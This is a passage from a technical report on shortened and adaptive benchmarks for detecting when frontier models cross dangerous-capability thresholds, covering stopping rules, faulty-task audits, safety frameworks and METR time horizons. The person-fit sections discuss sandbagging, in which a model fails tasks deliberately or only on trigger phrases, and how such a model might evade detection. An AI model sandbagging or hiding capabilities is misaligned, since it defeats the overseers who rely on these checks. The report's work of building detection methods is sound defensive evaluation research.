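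Bartroff and colleagues also tested a more efficient rule, the modified Haybittle–Peto test, which compares an edge with the ability that best fits the results so far, rather than with the other edge as Wald's ratio does. With the miss rate at 5%, it shortened the average test from 44 questions to 25 for candidates at the upper edge, and from 28 to 13 for those well above the cut. With content quotas and a limit on how often each question could appear, it needed about 30 questions at the upper edge. To keep the quotas roughly balanced wherever a test stops, the evaluator takes the next task from the category furthest behind its share.

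### Tasks at the cut or at the current estimate

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so their results provide different amounts of evidence. A pass adds the logarithm of P(upper)/P(lower) to the running total, where P(upper) and P(lower) are the chances that models at the upper and lower edges, respectively, pass that task. A failure adds the logarithm of the same ratio, calculated with the chances of failing. The evaluator can choose the tasks that give the most information at the cut or, as in the adaptive loop, at the current ability estimate.

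For a model near the cut, the two rules soon choose similar tasks. For a model far from the cut, the tasks they choose can still add similar amounts to the total. Suppose discrimination is 1.5, the region extends 0.4 units either side of the cut, and the model is two units above the cut. A task at the cut and a task at the model's own ability each add 0.54 on average, while a task halfway between them adds 0.76. Bartroff and colleagues report that earlier simulations also found that choosing tasks by how well they separate two abilities can beat both rules.

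Choosing tasks at the cut lets the evaluator fix and publish their order in advance, because the order does not depend on the model's results. Choosing at the current estimate is better if the evaluator also wants to know how far the model is above or below the cut.

### Other stopping rules

Some evaluators stop testing when a score is precise enough, regardless of where the threshold is. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when the 97% interval for a pass rate is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials of about 200 tasks with ten attempts each, stopping at a width of five points removed 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average.

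When the estimated pass rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. This makes the tool less likely to stop early and miss a rare success. None of the nine trials had a pass rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

A precision rule can stop testing too late or too early for a threshold decision. If the threshold is 75%, a model that passes 20% of tasks is clearly below it long before its score is precise to within 2.5 points. A model at 74% may reach that precision while its interval still includes the threshold, so the evaluator cannot tell which side of it the model is on.

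In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) include a rule that stops testing once a model is confidently above or below a threshold. They warn that checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly raises the error rate. Five equally spaced checks, each at a nominal 5% error rate, give an overall rate of 14%. They correct for this with Pocock's method, which requires stronger evidence at every check. With five checks, a result has to be 2.41 standard errors from the threshold instead of 1.96.

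An evaluator who wants to check the results after every task can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build one using predictions based on earlier models' results. If those predictions are wrong, the intervals narrow more slowly but stay valid, which is useful when a new model may be unlike its predecessors. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing tasks at random worked better than choosing them adaptively.

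### Practical limits

Agent tasks can take hours, and evaluators usually run many at once. If each task takes two hours, a fixed test of 65 tasks run in parallel finishes in two hours, while 37 tasks run one after another take about three days. Testing in batches is a good compromise. If the evaluator in the worked case checks the results after every ten tasks, testing an upper-edge model takes about 44 tasks instead of 37, but only four or five rounds.

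Testing successive checkpoints also raises the error rate, even if each test is valid on its own. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, all at the lower edge, using new tasks each time. With a 3.8% false alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 53%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer could require 15 more passes than failures before reporting a crossing. A checkpoint that has reached the upper edge would then need about 71 tasks on average instead of 37. Using the same tasks every time produces fewer separate false alarms, but an unlucky set could hide a crossing at several checkpoints in a row.

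Finally, an evaluator can compare models that took different tasks only through the fitted item response model. Suppose one model passes half of a set of easy tasks and another passes half of a set of hard ones. Because their pass rates are equal, the second model's higher ability estimate depends entirely on the difficulty estimates. If the evaluator has overestimated the difficulty of the hard tasks by one unit, the second model's ability estimate is also about one unit too high, while the first model's is unaffected. With a fixed order of tasks at the cut, a model that stops after 20 tasks has taken the same first 20 as every other model, so anyone can compare their results on those tasks directly.

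## What the removed tasks could still reveal

Keeping unsolved tasks adds few runs under adaptive testing, because only strong models reach them. But an unsolved task is useful only if a strong enough model can pass it, and some tasks go unsolved because their tests are wrong.

### Faulty tasks among the often failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. According to Moen (2026), these were the problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject working solutions. The Decoder explains that such tests require particular implementation details or check for functions that the task never mentions.

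The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that writes working code for every problem but never matches the hidden requirements in the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so an evaluator using an 85% threshold would miss its crossing.

A model can pass a faulty task's tests by remembering the original fix, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some original fixes. Passing such a task may therefore show memory rather than skill, which can cause a false alarm.

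These faults don't justify deleting every task that models fail, since up to 56 of the 138 audited problems were sound. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At least 417 tasks therefore went from failed to passed, and an evaluator who had deleted the failed tasks at the start would have lost all of them. However, SWE-Bench Pro also turned out to need repairs.

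### Using the pass matrix to find suspects

Checking tasks by hand is slow, so evaluators use the pass matrix to decide which to check first. The usual sign of a faulty task is that strong models fail it more often than weak ones.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the results of 114 models on nearly 21,000 tasks. In each task, the model had to choose the correct or better answer from a short list. They fitted each task's results with one curve that rises with ability to 100%, as expected for a sound task, and another that ends at zero. The second curve suits a task with a wrong answer key, because stronger models choose the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong. They flagged the tasks that the second curve fitted better.

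Suppose eight models answer a question with four options. The four weakest guess, and one of them matches the key, while the four strongest all choose another option. If the chance of matching is 25% for the weak models and zero for the strong ones, the probability of these results is 0.25 × 0.75³, or 0.105. If the chance of matching cannot fall as models get stronger, the best fit is a one in eight chance for every model, which gives 0.125 × 0.875⁷, or 0.049. The results therefore favour a fault by only about two to one. With 80 models and the same proportions, they would favour it by about 2,000 to one.

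Of the 874 tasks the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged tasks. Among the 200 most suspect, 95% were mislabelled, not counting those with no single best answer. In the top 100, the same share was 98% when the method used all 114 models, 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. These figures rely on GPT-5.4's classification of tasks as mislabelled, and it may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement leads to a flag.

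Sound tasks can produce the same pattern. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that two experts had independently answered correctly. On questions like these six, weak models seem to guess while stronger models choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged tasks as candidates for review and don't change an answer key because of a flag alone.

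The number of flagged tasks also depends heavily on the method and the models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ordered six models by strength, ran each 20 times per task, and flagged tasks on which stronger models did worse by more than chance would explain. With three sets of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA questions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% with one set of models and 28% with another. Their test allows a 5% false-positive rate per task, so chance alone could account for the 4%.

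Neither method can flag a task that no model passes, because its pass rate is zero at every ability. Land and Bikel removed such tasks before fitting, and manually inspected the 27 on which every generative model disagreed with the key. If all the models choose the same wrong option, the evaluator has reason to suspect the key. For a programming task, the evaluator has to look at the failed attempts. OpenAI did this on SWE-Bench Pro with an automated pipeline that reviewed models' attempts and failure records.

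### Repair, delete or keep

If a reviewer finds a fixable fault in a task, repairing it is usually best, because the task may still be one of the few hard enough to reveal a new capability. The evaluator then has to rescore the saved answers or rerun at least the strongest reference models, since a reference model that failed the faulty version may pass the repaired one.

Deleting a task makes sense if it has no defensible answer or would take more work to fix than to replace. The evaluator then has to reconsider the cutoff score. If no model could honestly pass the 82 faulty problems on SWE-bench Verified, a cutoff of 375 passes can stay, although it rises from 75% of the benchmark to 90%. But if the people who chose the cutoff expected a model at the threshold to pass some of the 82, it was too high from the start and they should set it again.

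A task with no fault should stay, no matter how many models have failed it. Tasks still awaiting review can stay in the benchmark without counting towards the score, as long as someone reads any passing attempt.

### Failures on solved-by-all tasks

Tasks that every earlier model solved are a useful check on the evaluation. If a new frontier model fails a task that 20 weaker models passed, the test setup may be broken, the model may be unreliable, or it may be failing deliberately. Any of these can also lower its score on harder tasks and hide a threshold crossing.

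Repeating the failed task helps separate the first two explanations. A missing tool or a bug in the scoring software should cause the same failure every time, whereas an unreliable model will sometimes pass. Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to recognise because the model can choose which tasks to fail.

### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. Suppose six tasks each have discrimination 1.5, with difficulties of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Model F passes the three easiest. Model G fails the easiest but passes the next two and the hardest. Both pass three tasks, so both have an ability estimate of 0 and would get the same verdict at any cutoff.

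Multiplying the probabilities of the individual results gives 36% for F's pattern and 0.02% for G's. The statistic l_z is the logarithm of this product minus the logarithm's expected value, divided by the logarithm's standard deviation. It is 0.8 for F and −4.9 for G, and strongly negative values are suspicious.

The check works only if the test includes tasks whose results are fairly predictable. When a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, all patterns are equally probable, so none looks suspicious. The check therefore loses most of its power if an evaluator selects only tasks at the cut or uses an adaptive test that matches tasks to the model's ability. Adding some tasks that nearly every model passes restores part of that power.

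Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 tasks from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some runs applied this instruction to every task, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only to tasks containing a trigger phrase. They set the cutoff at an l_z of −0.87, which falsely flagged 10% of 171 unaltered models.

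| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Tasks with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every task | 11 of 31 | 35% |

A model that changes its behaviour on every task looks much like an ordinary model with a different ability, so person-fit often misses it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared each model's ability estimate from a 40-task test with its earlier estimate, which caught 84% of these runs. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. But the second check needs an earlier result from the same model, so it can't be used on a model that no one has tested before.

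These rates may not carry over to capability tests. Extra caution generally raises a model's score on HarmBench, because refusing a harmful request counts as a pass, whereas a model hiding a dangerous capability would lower its score on a capability test. The models were also following a prompt, and a model trained to avoid detection could be harder to catch. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for 28 of 31 runs is about 74% to 98%.

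A 10% false-positive rate also means that most flags may be wrong. Suppose one model in 100 underperforms selectively and the check catches 90% of those models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten that underperform and 99 of the 990 that don't, so about 8% of the flags would be correct. A model with unusually uneven skills can also have a suspicious pattern of results. Before concluding that a model is underperforming deliberately, an evaluator should check the setup, repeat the unexpected failures and read the transcripts.

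### Transcripts of solved tasks

A transcript records how a model worked on a task, including its messages, tool use and, where available, reasoning. Two models can pass the same task with different degrees of skill. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tests whether these differences can predict how well a model does on harder tasks.

The study grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each of the two most recent periods, late 2025 and early 2026, it used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as reference models and predicted the abilities of eight new ones. It covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it, and the remaining tasks measured true ability. The predictions used only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated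 task.

The most accurate method was pairwise judging. A language model read two correct transcripts for the same task and chose the one that it thought came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models showed how the judge's choices relate to differences in ability. The estimate for a new model from comparisons with one reference model is

θ(new) = θ(reference) + ln(w/(1 − w)) / k

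where w is the share of comparisons that the new model wins and k is the judge's sensitivity to ability. If the reference model has ability 1.0, k is 1.2 and the new model wins 75% of the comparisons, its estimated ability is 1.0 + 1.10/1.2, or about 1.9. The full method averages such estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge is more reliable.

Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a weak baseline that gives every new model the average ability of the reference models. Its typical error is still about 0.5 units of ability. If errors were normally distributed around zero, an evaluator would miss a model 0.5 units above the cut about 16% of the time. In coding and cybersecurity, the best model in the study improved by about 0.8 units between late 2025 and early 2026, so an error of 0.5 is more than half of that progress.

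The advantage is smaller when the tasks are easier. When the study kept only tasks that all the reference and new models solved, pairwise judging still roughly halved the baseline error overall. It cut the error by 81% in coding, 60% in cybersecurity and only 19% in mathematics, and did no better than the baseline in science. Transcripts of agents using tools may contain more useful differences than short answers to science questions.

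The judge can also choose a transcript for poor reasons. In one physics example, it chose the stronger model's answer for its more detailed derivation but missed a mistake in it. Judging more tasks does not always help, because a consistent bias doesn't average out.

The most serious failure for threshold testing came with the first reasoning models in early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judges, chosen from older models, underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the reasoning models' error only to 3.37. If the threshold had been up to two units below these models' true abilities, an evaluator relying on the estimates would have missed every crossing.

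Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning, which also makes predictions less accurate. Without the reasoning, the mean squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding. An unexpectedly high estimate is therefore a good reason to run harder tasks, but a low estimate isn't enough to show that a model is below the threshold.

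### How many to keep and how often to run them

The evidence supports reviewing unsolved tasks and keeping all the sound ones, at least in an adaptive pool. Results from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro show that often-failed tasks can include many that are faulty and many that the next models will solve. Nobody has established how often to repeat the review, but it is reasonable to review every unsolved task once, and again if a much stronger generation of models still fails it.

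A small sample of solved-by-all tasks is enough to catch a badly broken setup. Suppose the evaluator investigates whenever a model fails two or more of them. The table shows how often this rule would trigger an investigation if each task independently had a 1% chance of failure in a sound setup and a 10% or 30% chance in a broken one.

| Solved-by-all tasks run | Sound setup | 10% failures | 30% failures |
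|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 26% | 85% |
| 20 | 2% | 61% | 99% |
| 40 | 6% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Even a 10% failure rate can hide a threshold crossing. In the 100-task example, it would lower the new model's passes from 77 to about 69, below the cut of 75. Each evaluation should include at least 20 tasks that all models solved, though this minimum is a judgement based on the assumed failure rates. At SWE-bench Verified's median cost of $3.26 a task, they would add about $65. The evaluator should draw a new random sample each time that covers every tool the harder tasks need, and run more of these tasks whenever the scaffold changes.

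Person-fit needs more tasks, with a spread of difficulties. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated one version of their test with 100 tasks instead of 196, they flagged all 11 runs in which the model was over-cautious only in its weakest category. An evaluator could run about 100 tasks before a major release decision rather than at every training checkpoint. That schedule is also a judgement, since the researchers did not test how often to run the check.

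Transcript comparisons can use the same runs. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, comparisons on a tenth of the available tasks, at most ten per field, beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity. Judging cost about $6 for each half-year's models. In science, the error nearly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.47, when the reference models were two half-years older than the new models instead of one. This supports updating the reference models every six months, and sooner if developers change how they train models, as they did with the first reasoning models.

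## Using short tests in decisions about frontier models

A developer has to decide what the test results mean for a release or for the next stage of training. The rules for these decisions are in the developer's safety framework.

### How frameworks word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May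 that this framework is still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April, Google added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

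An evaluator can't derive a cutoff score from words like "many", "hardened" or "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, partly because such words came without measurable conditions.

Some thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in self-improvement if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts several months. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold from the AI company Magic under which a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover new flaws. These numbers describe real-world effects, so an evaluator still has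 to work out which benchmark score would predict those effects.

Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. One of Anthropic's thresholds was AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, because readers could also take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. If a shortage of computing power held back experiments, a model could double researchers' productivity but speed up progress by much less, so it would cross the threshold only under the productivity reading.

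### From a description to a cut

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers. Each test measures a proxy for the dangerous capability and has an "indicative threshold", a cutoff chosen in advance. The framework doesn't list the cutoffs. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then reviews the scores with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, so a score above the cutoff doesn't determine the decision by itself.

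In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether an Amazon model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their study shows how much evaluators must specify before they can measure whether a model meets a threshold described in words. They first defined a non-expert by minimum and maximum levels of education, set the type of attack in scope, and chose publicly available tools as the baseline. Some participants planned with the model and others with only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

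Whether the model appeared to cross the threshold depended on the criterion. In all four fields, some plans written with the model's help were rated equivalent to expert instruction. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed only in the radiological field that the model materially improved plans compared with public tools. A short test that measured only expert-level instruction would have suggested a crossing in all four fields. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat such results as preliminary signals, separate from confirmed findings. Amazon used the findings to decide on safeguards and deployment.

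A proxy can also miss crossings. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in late 2026 that common industry limits on capability should be based on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is a continuous measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, so it could register progress even when a model passes no new tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values are hard to compare between companies. If step-by-step reasoning took a model over a threshold, perplexity alone would not show it.

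Developers sometimes replace a test while keeping the threshold the same. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. It considered the new tasks a stronger test of the same level of ability, which is being able to do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. An evaluator who makes such a change needs to reset the cutoff score, because scores on the old tasks don't carry over to the new ones.

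### Ruling a capability out and establishing it

An evaluator rules out a capability by showing that the model is below the threshold, and establishes the capability by showing that the model is above it. Failing to show one doesn't prove the other. Suppose the threshold is a 75% pass rate, and a model passes 70 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. The 95% interval for its pass rate on the whole pool is about 61% to 79%, which includes the threshold, so the evaluator can't draw either conclusion. The evaluator could rule the capability out if the model passed 65 tasks or fewer, and establish it if the model passed 83 or more.

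Human studies have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). With so few teams, it could easily have missed a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that the models gave no help.

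Low scores are also weaker evidence than they look because evaluators may not elicit a model's full capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later achieve with the model, since scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving. A sound score above the cutoff can therefore establish a capability, but ruling one out requires a score well below it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model without further safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

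Anthropic has found such margins hard to measure. In its 2024 review, it said that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer then mentioned in its policy. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it had to publish one for Opus 4.6, and did, whether or not it could show which side of the threshold the model was on.

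OpenAI went through both stages with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September, 25 days later and after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold.

A developer's actions during such a period matter as much as the cut. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold, before any formal finding. A developer that waited for proof would leave the model without stronger safeguards throughout the period.

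The capability description that a cut is based on may also change. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. But in October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 wording to explain the Critical rating of a newer, cheaper model. If a rewrite changes the definition, OpenAI will have to check whether each cut still represents the same capability.

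### METR's time horizon

A widely used measure from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, shows what happens when a set of tasks has too few hard ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

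P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI model's horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The formula resembles the two-parameter model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. But each AI model has its own slope, and the formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult.

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

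If a developer had set a cut at 8 hours on this measure, the result would establish a crossing, because the whole interval is above 8 hours. With a cut at 16 or 40 hours, the evaluator could neither establish nor rule out a crossing. With a cut at 160 hours, about a month of one person's work, the interval would seem to rule out a crossing, but almost none of the evidence comes from tasks close to that long. A cut that long is plausible, since according to Jackson and colleagues, one of Meta's cyber thresholds concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

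With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the slope. The table shows the horizon that different slopes would imply for a model that passes 80% of four-hour tasks.

| Slope β | Doublings beyond four hours | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 27 hours |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 16 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 12 hours |

The five longest tasks are too few to show which slope is right. If success on each task were independent, a model with a 50% chance per task would pass at least four of them 19% of the time, while a model with an 80% chance would pass three or fewer 26% of the time.

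In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, lowering its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses how much modelling choices matter. A 20% reduction would lower an 18-hour estimate to 14.4 hours and reverse a verdict based on a 16-hour threshold, even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

Shortening this set at random would make the problem worse, because a random tenth of METR's tasks has a 58% chance of containing none of the five longest. This is true even though random samples are hard to outperform on stronger models, as described in earlier sections. An evaluator with a high threshold should keep all five of the longest tasks and save money by running fewer of the shorter ones.

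There is also little other public evidence to check the time horizons against. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR's time horizon programme.

### Two-stage testing

A developer can use a short test to decide when to run the full benchmark. Suppose a full run uses 100 units of the testing budget, 30 for the short test and 70 for the remaining tasks. Full runs on 20 checkpoints would use 2,000 units. The developer could instead run the short test on every checkpoint and the remaining tasks only when the short test raises an alarm. With three alarms, the total would be 20 × 30 + 3 × 70 = 810 units.

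OpenAI's framework has a similar design. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the internal review group may conclude that the model hasn't reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out the dangerous capability.

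In this design, the second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its missed crossings. Suppose a model is 0.4 units of ability above the cut, and the two stages have the error rates calculated earlier for 20 and 40 tasks at the cut. If their errors are independent, the first stage detects 91% of crossings and the second confirms 97% of those, so the developer detects only 88%. Running the longer test on every model would detect 97%.

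The developer can recover most of this loss by lowering the first stage's alarm line. Lowering it by 0.3 units reduces that stage's misses from 9% to 1%, so the two stages together detect 96% of crossings. The first stage then raises more false alarms, but their main effect is the added expense of second-stage tests. If all 20 checkpoints were 0.4 units below the cut, the expected cost would rise from 726 to 1,118 units, still little more than half the cost of 20 full runs. The first-stage line should therefore be lower than the line for the final verdict.

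The choice of first-stage tasks matters too. If the short test consists only of the 30 mixed tasks in the 100-task example, the strong new model's estimated score of 68 doesn't lead the evaluator to run the other 70 tasks, which would show that the model has crossed the cut.

One remedy is to add a few unsolved tasks to the first stage and treat a pass on any of them as an alarm. The new model can pass 9 of the 30 unsolved tasks, so a random draw of five has an 86% chance of including at least one that it passes, and a draw of ten has a 99% chance. False alarms should be manageable. The modified coding agents in an earlier section had a 1.5% success rate on previously unsolved tasks. At that rate, a model no stronger than its predecessors would set off the alarm about 7% of the time with five tasks and 14% with ten. A near-perfect score on the mixed tasks should also count as an alarm.

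Google instead fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks whether capabilities have changed materially, using information such as the model's size and its performance on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that a model is still below a critical level. If further training improves one dangerous skill but barely changes general benchmark scores, the first check might not lead to a new assessment.

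Google's alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or adjust these thresholds if progress is faster than expected. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable after a proper investigation, since a threshold that every new model exceeds is no longer a useful alert. But if the investigation is wrong, raising the threshold makes the next crossing harder to detect.

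A developer can limit how long a missed crossing goes unnoticed by running the full benchmark on a schedule, regardless of alarms. In the 20-checkpoint example, a full run at every fifth checkpoint adds at most 280 units, bringing the total to at most 1,090. A crossing that the short test misses then goes unnoticed for at most four checkpoints, provided the full benchmark detects it. The last checkpoint before release also gets a full run. OpenAI likewise plans periodic deep dives to check its automated tests.

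Frequent full assessments can also be less reliable if they are rushed. Anthropic reported in its 2024 review that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. A short first stage is most useful between full assessments, when a developer may train several checkpoints.

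### Maintaining a short benchmark

Ndzomga proposes four phases for running a short agent benchmark. In the first, the operator runs five to ten agents on the full benchmark to estimate each task's pass rate, although stable results need about fifteen. In the second, the operator selects the tasks with pass rates of 30–70%. If fewer than 10% of tasks qualify, the operator widens the range to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. In the third, new agents run only the selected tasks, and the operator reports their rankings. If someone needs full-benchmark scores, the operator reports predicted scores with confidence intervals.

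The fourth phase is maintenance. Ndzomga recommends leaving the set of tasks unchanged, occasionally running the full benchmark, and selecting new tasks only if the rank correlation (ρ) between short and full results falls below 0.75. If the operator reports predicted scores, the regression that produces them needs refitting after every five to ten new agents.

These rules are for leaderboards, and most do little to improve a threshold test. The table compares them with rules meant to preserve threshold detection.

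| Rule | Rankings | Detection of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the band if it holds too few tasks | helps | little help, since even 15–85% excludes unsolved tasks |
| Refit the prediction after 5–10 agents | not needed | helps once the new agents include some near the cut |
| Reselect tasks if ρ falls below 0.75 | catches large failures | no protection |
| Make a full run after a jump in capability | helps | helps if something reveals the jump |
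| Keep a set of unsolved tasks | little effect until models pass some | helps directly |
| Keep common tasks in old and new versions | helps | helps if some are near the cut |

Rank correlation can be high even when an evaluator misses crossings. In the earlier example with six later models, both short benchmarks ranked the models perfectly, so ρ was 1, but an evaluator using one of them missed two of four crossings. The rule would never have required new tasks. It doesn't even ensure that the strongest model keeps its rank. If the best of ten models drops to sixth place on the short benchmark and the others keep their order, ρ is still 0.82.

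For a threshold test, the evaluator should compare the short test's verdict with the full benchmark's each time the full benchmark is run. One missed crossing is enough reason to change the tasks or the cutoff, because crossings are so rare that waiting for several could take years. If both versions place a model far below the cutoff, their agreement is only weak evidence that the short test would detect a crossing, so full runs are most useful on models near the cutoff.

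The rule to do a full run after a capability jump is more useful. Ndzomga treats a sudden rise in pass rates on the selected tasks as the sign of a jump. This would have worked on AutoformBench, because GPT-6 Astra passed nearly every task that earlier models had solved. It would fail if a model improved only on tasks outside the selection, so passes on the retained unsolved tasks should also trigger a full run. A new training method should trigger one too, because transcript comparisons badly underestimated the first reasoning models.

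### Linking old and new versions

When an evaluator replaces tasks, scores on the old and new versions may not mean the same thing. Costa compared METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 using the seven AI systems with results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new horizons to old ones had a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that all horizons change by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, if one system's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

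Suppose the two versions agree at one hour, and a developer has set a cut of 16 hours on the old version. The equivalent cut on the new version is then about 28 hours, but it ranges from 17 to 47 hours across Costa's interval. Keeping the cut at 16 hours would make false alarms more likely. Converting it to 28 hours could cause missed crossings if the true equivalent is 17 hours.

Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems with the same spread of scores and noise. The slope can also depend on the scale used for the scores. For six systems tested on both MMLU and a harder successor, Costa found a slope of 0.98 using log-odds and 1.31 using percentages.

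Costa recommends planning for links between test versions by choosing common systems or common tasks that cover the old range of scores and several model families. A threshold test also needs common tasks near the cut score. If every common task is easy, the evaluator can link the versions well for weak models but learns almost nothing about scores near the cut.

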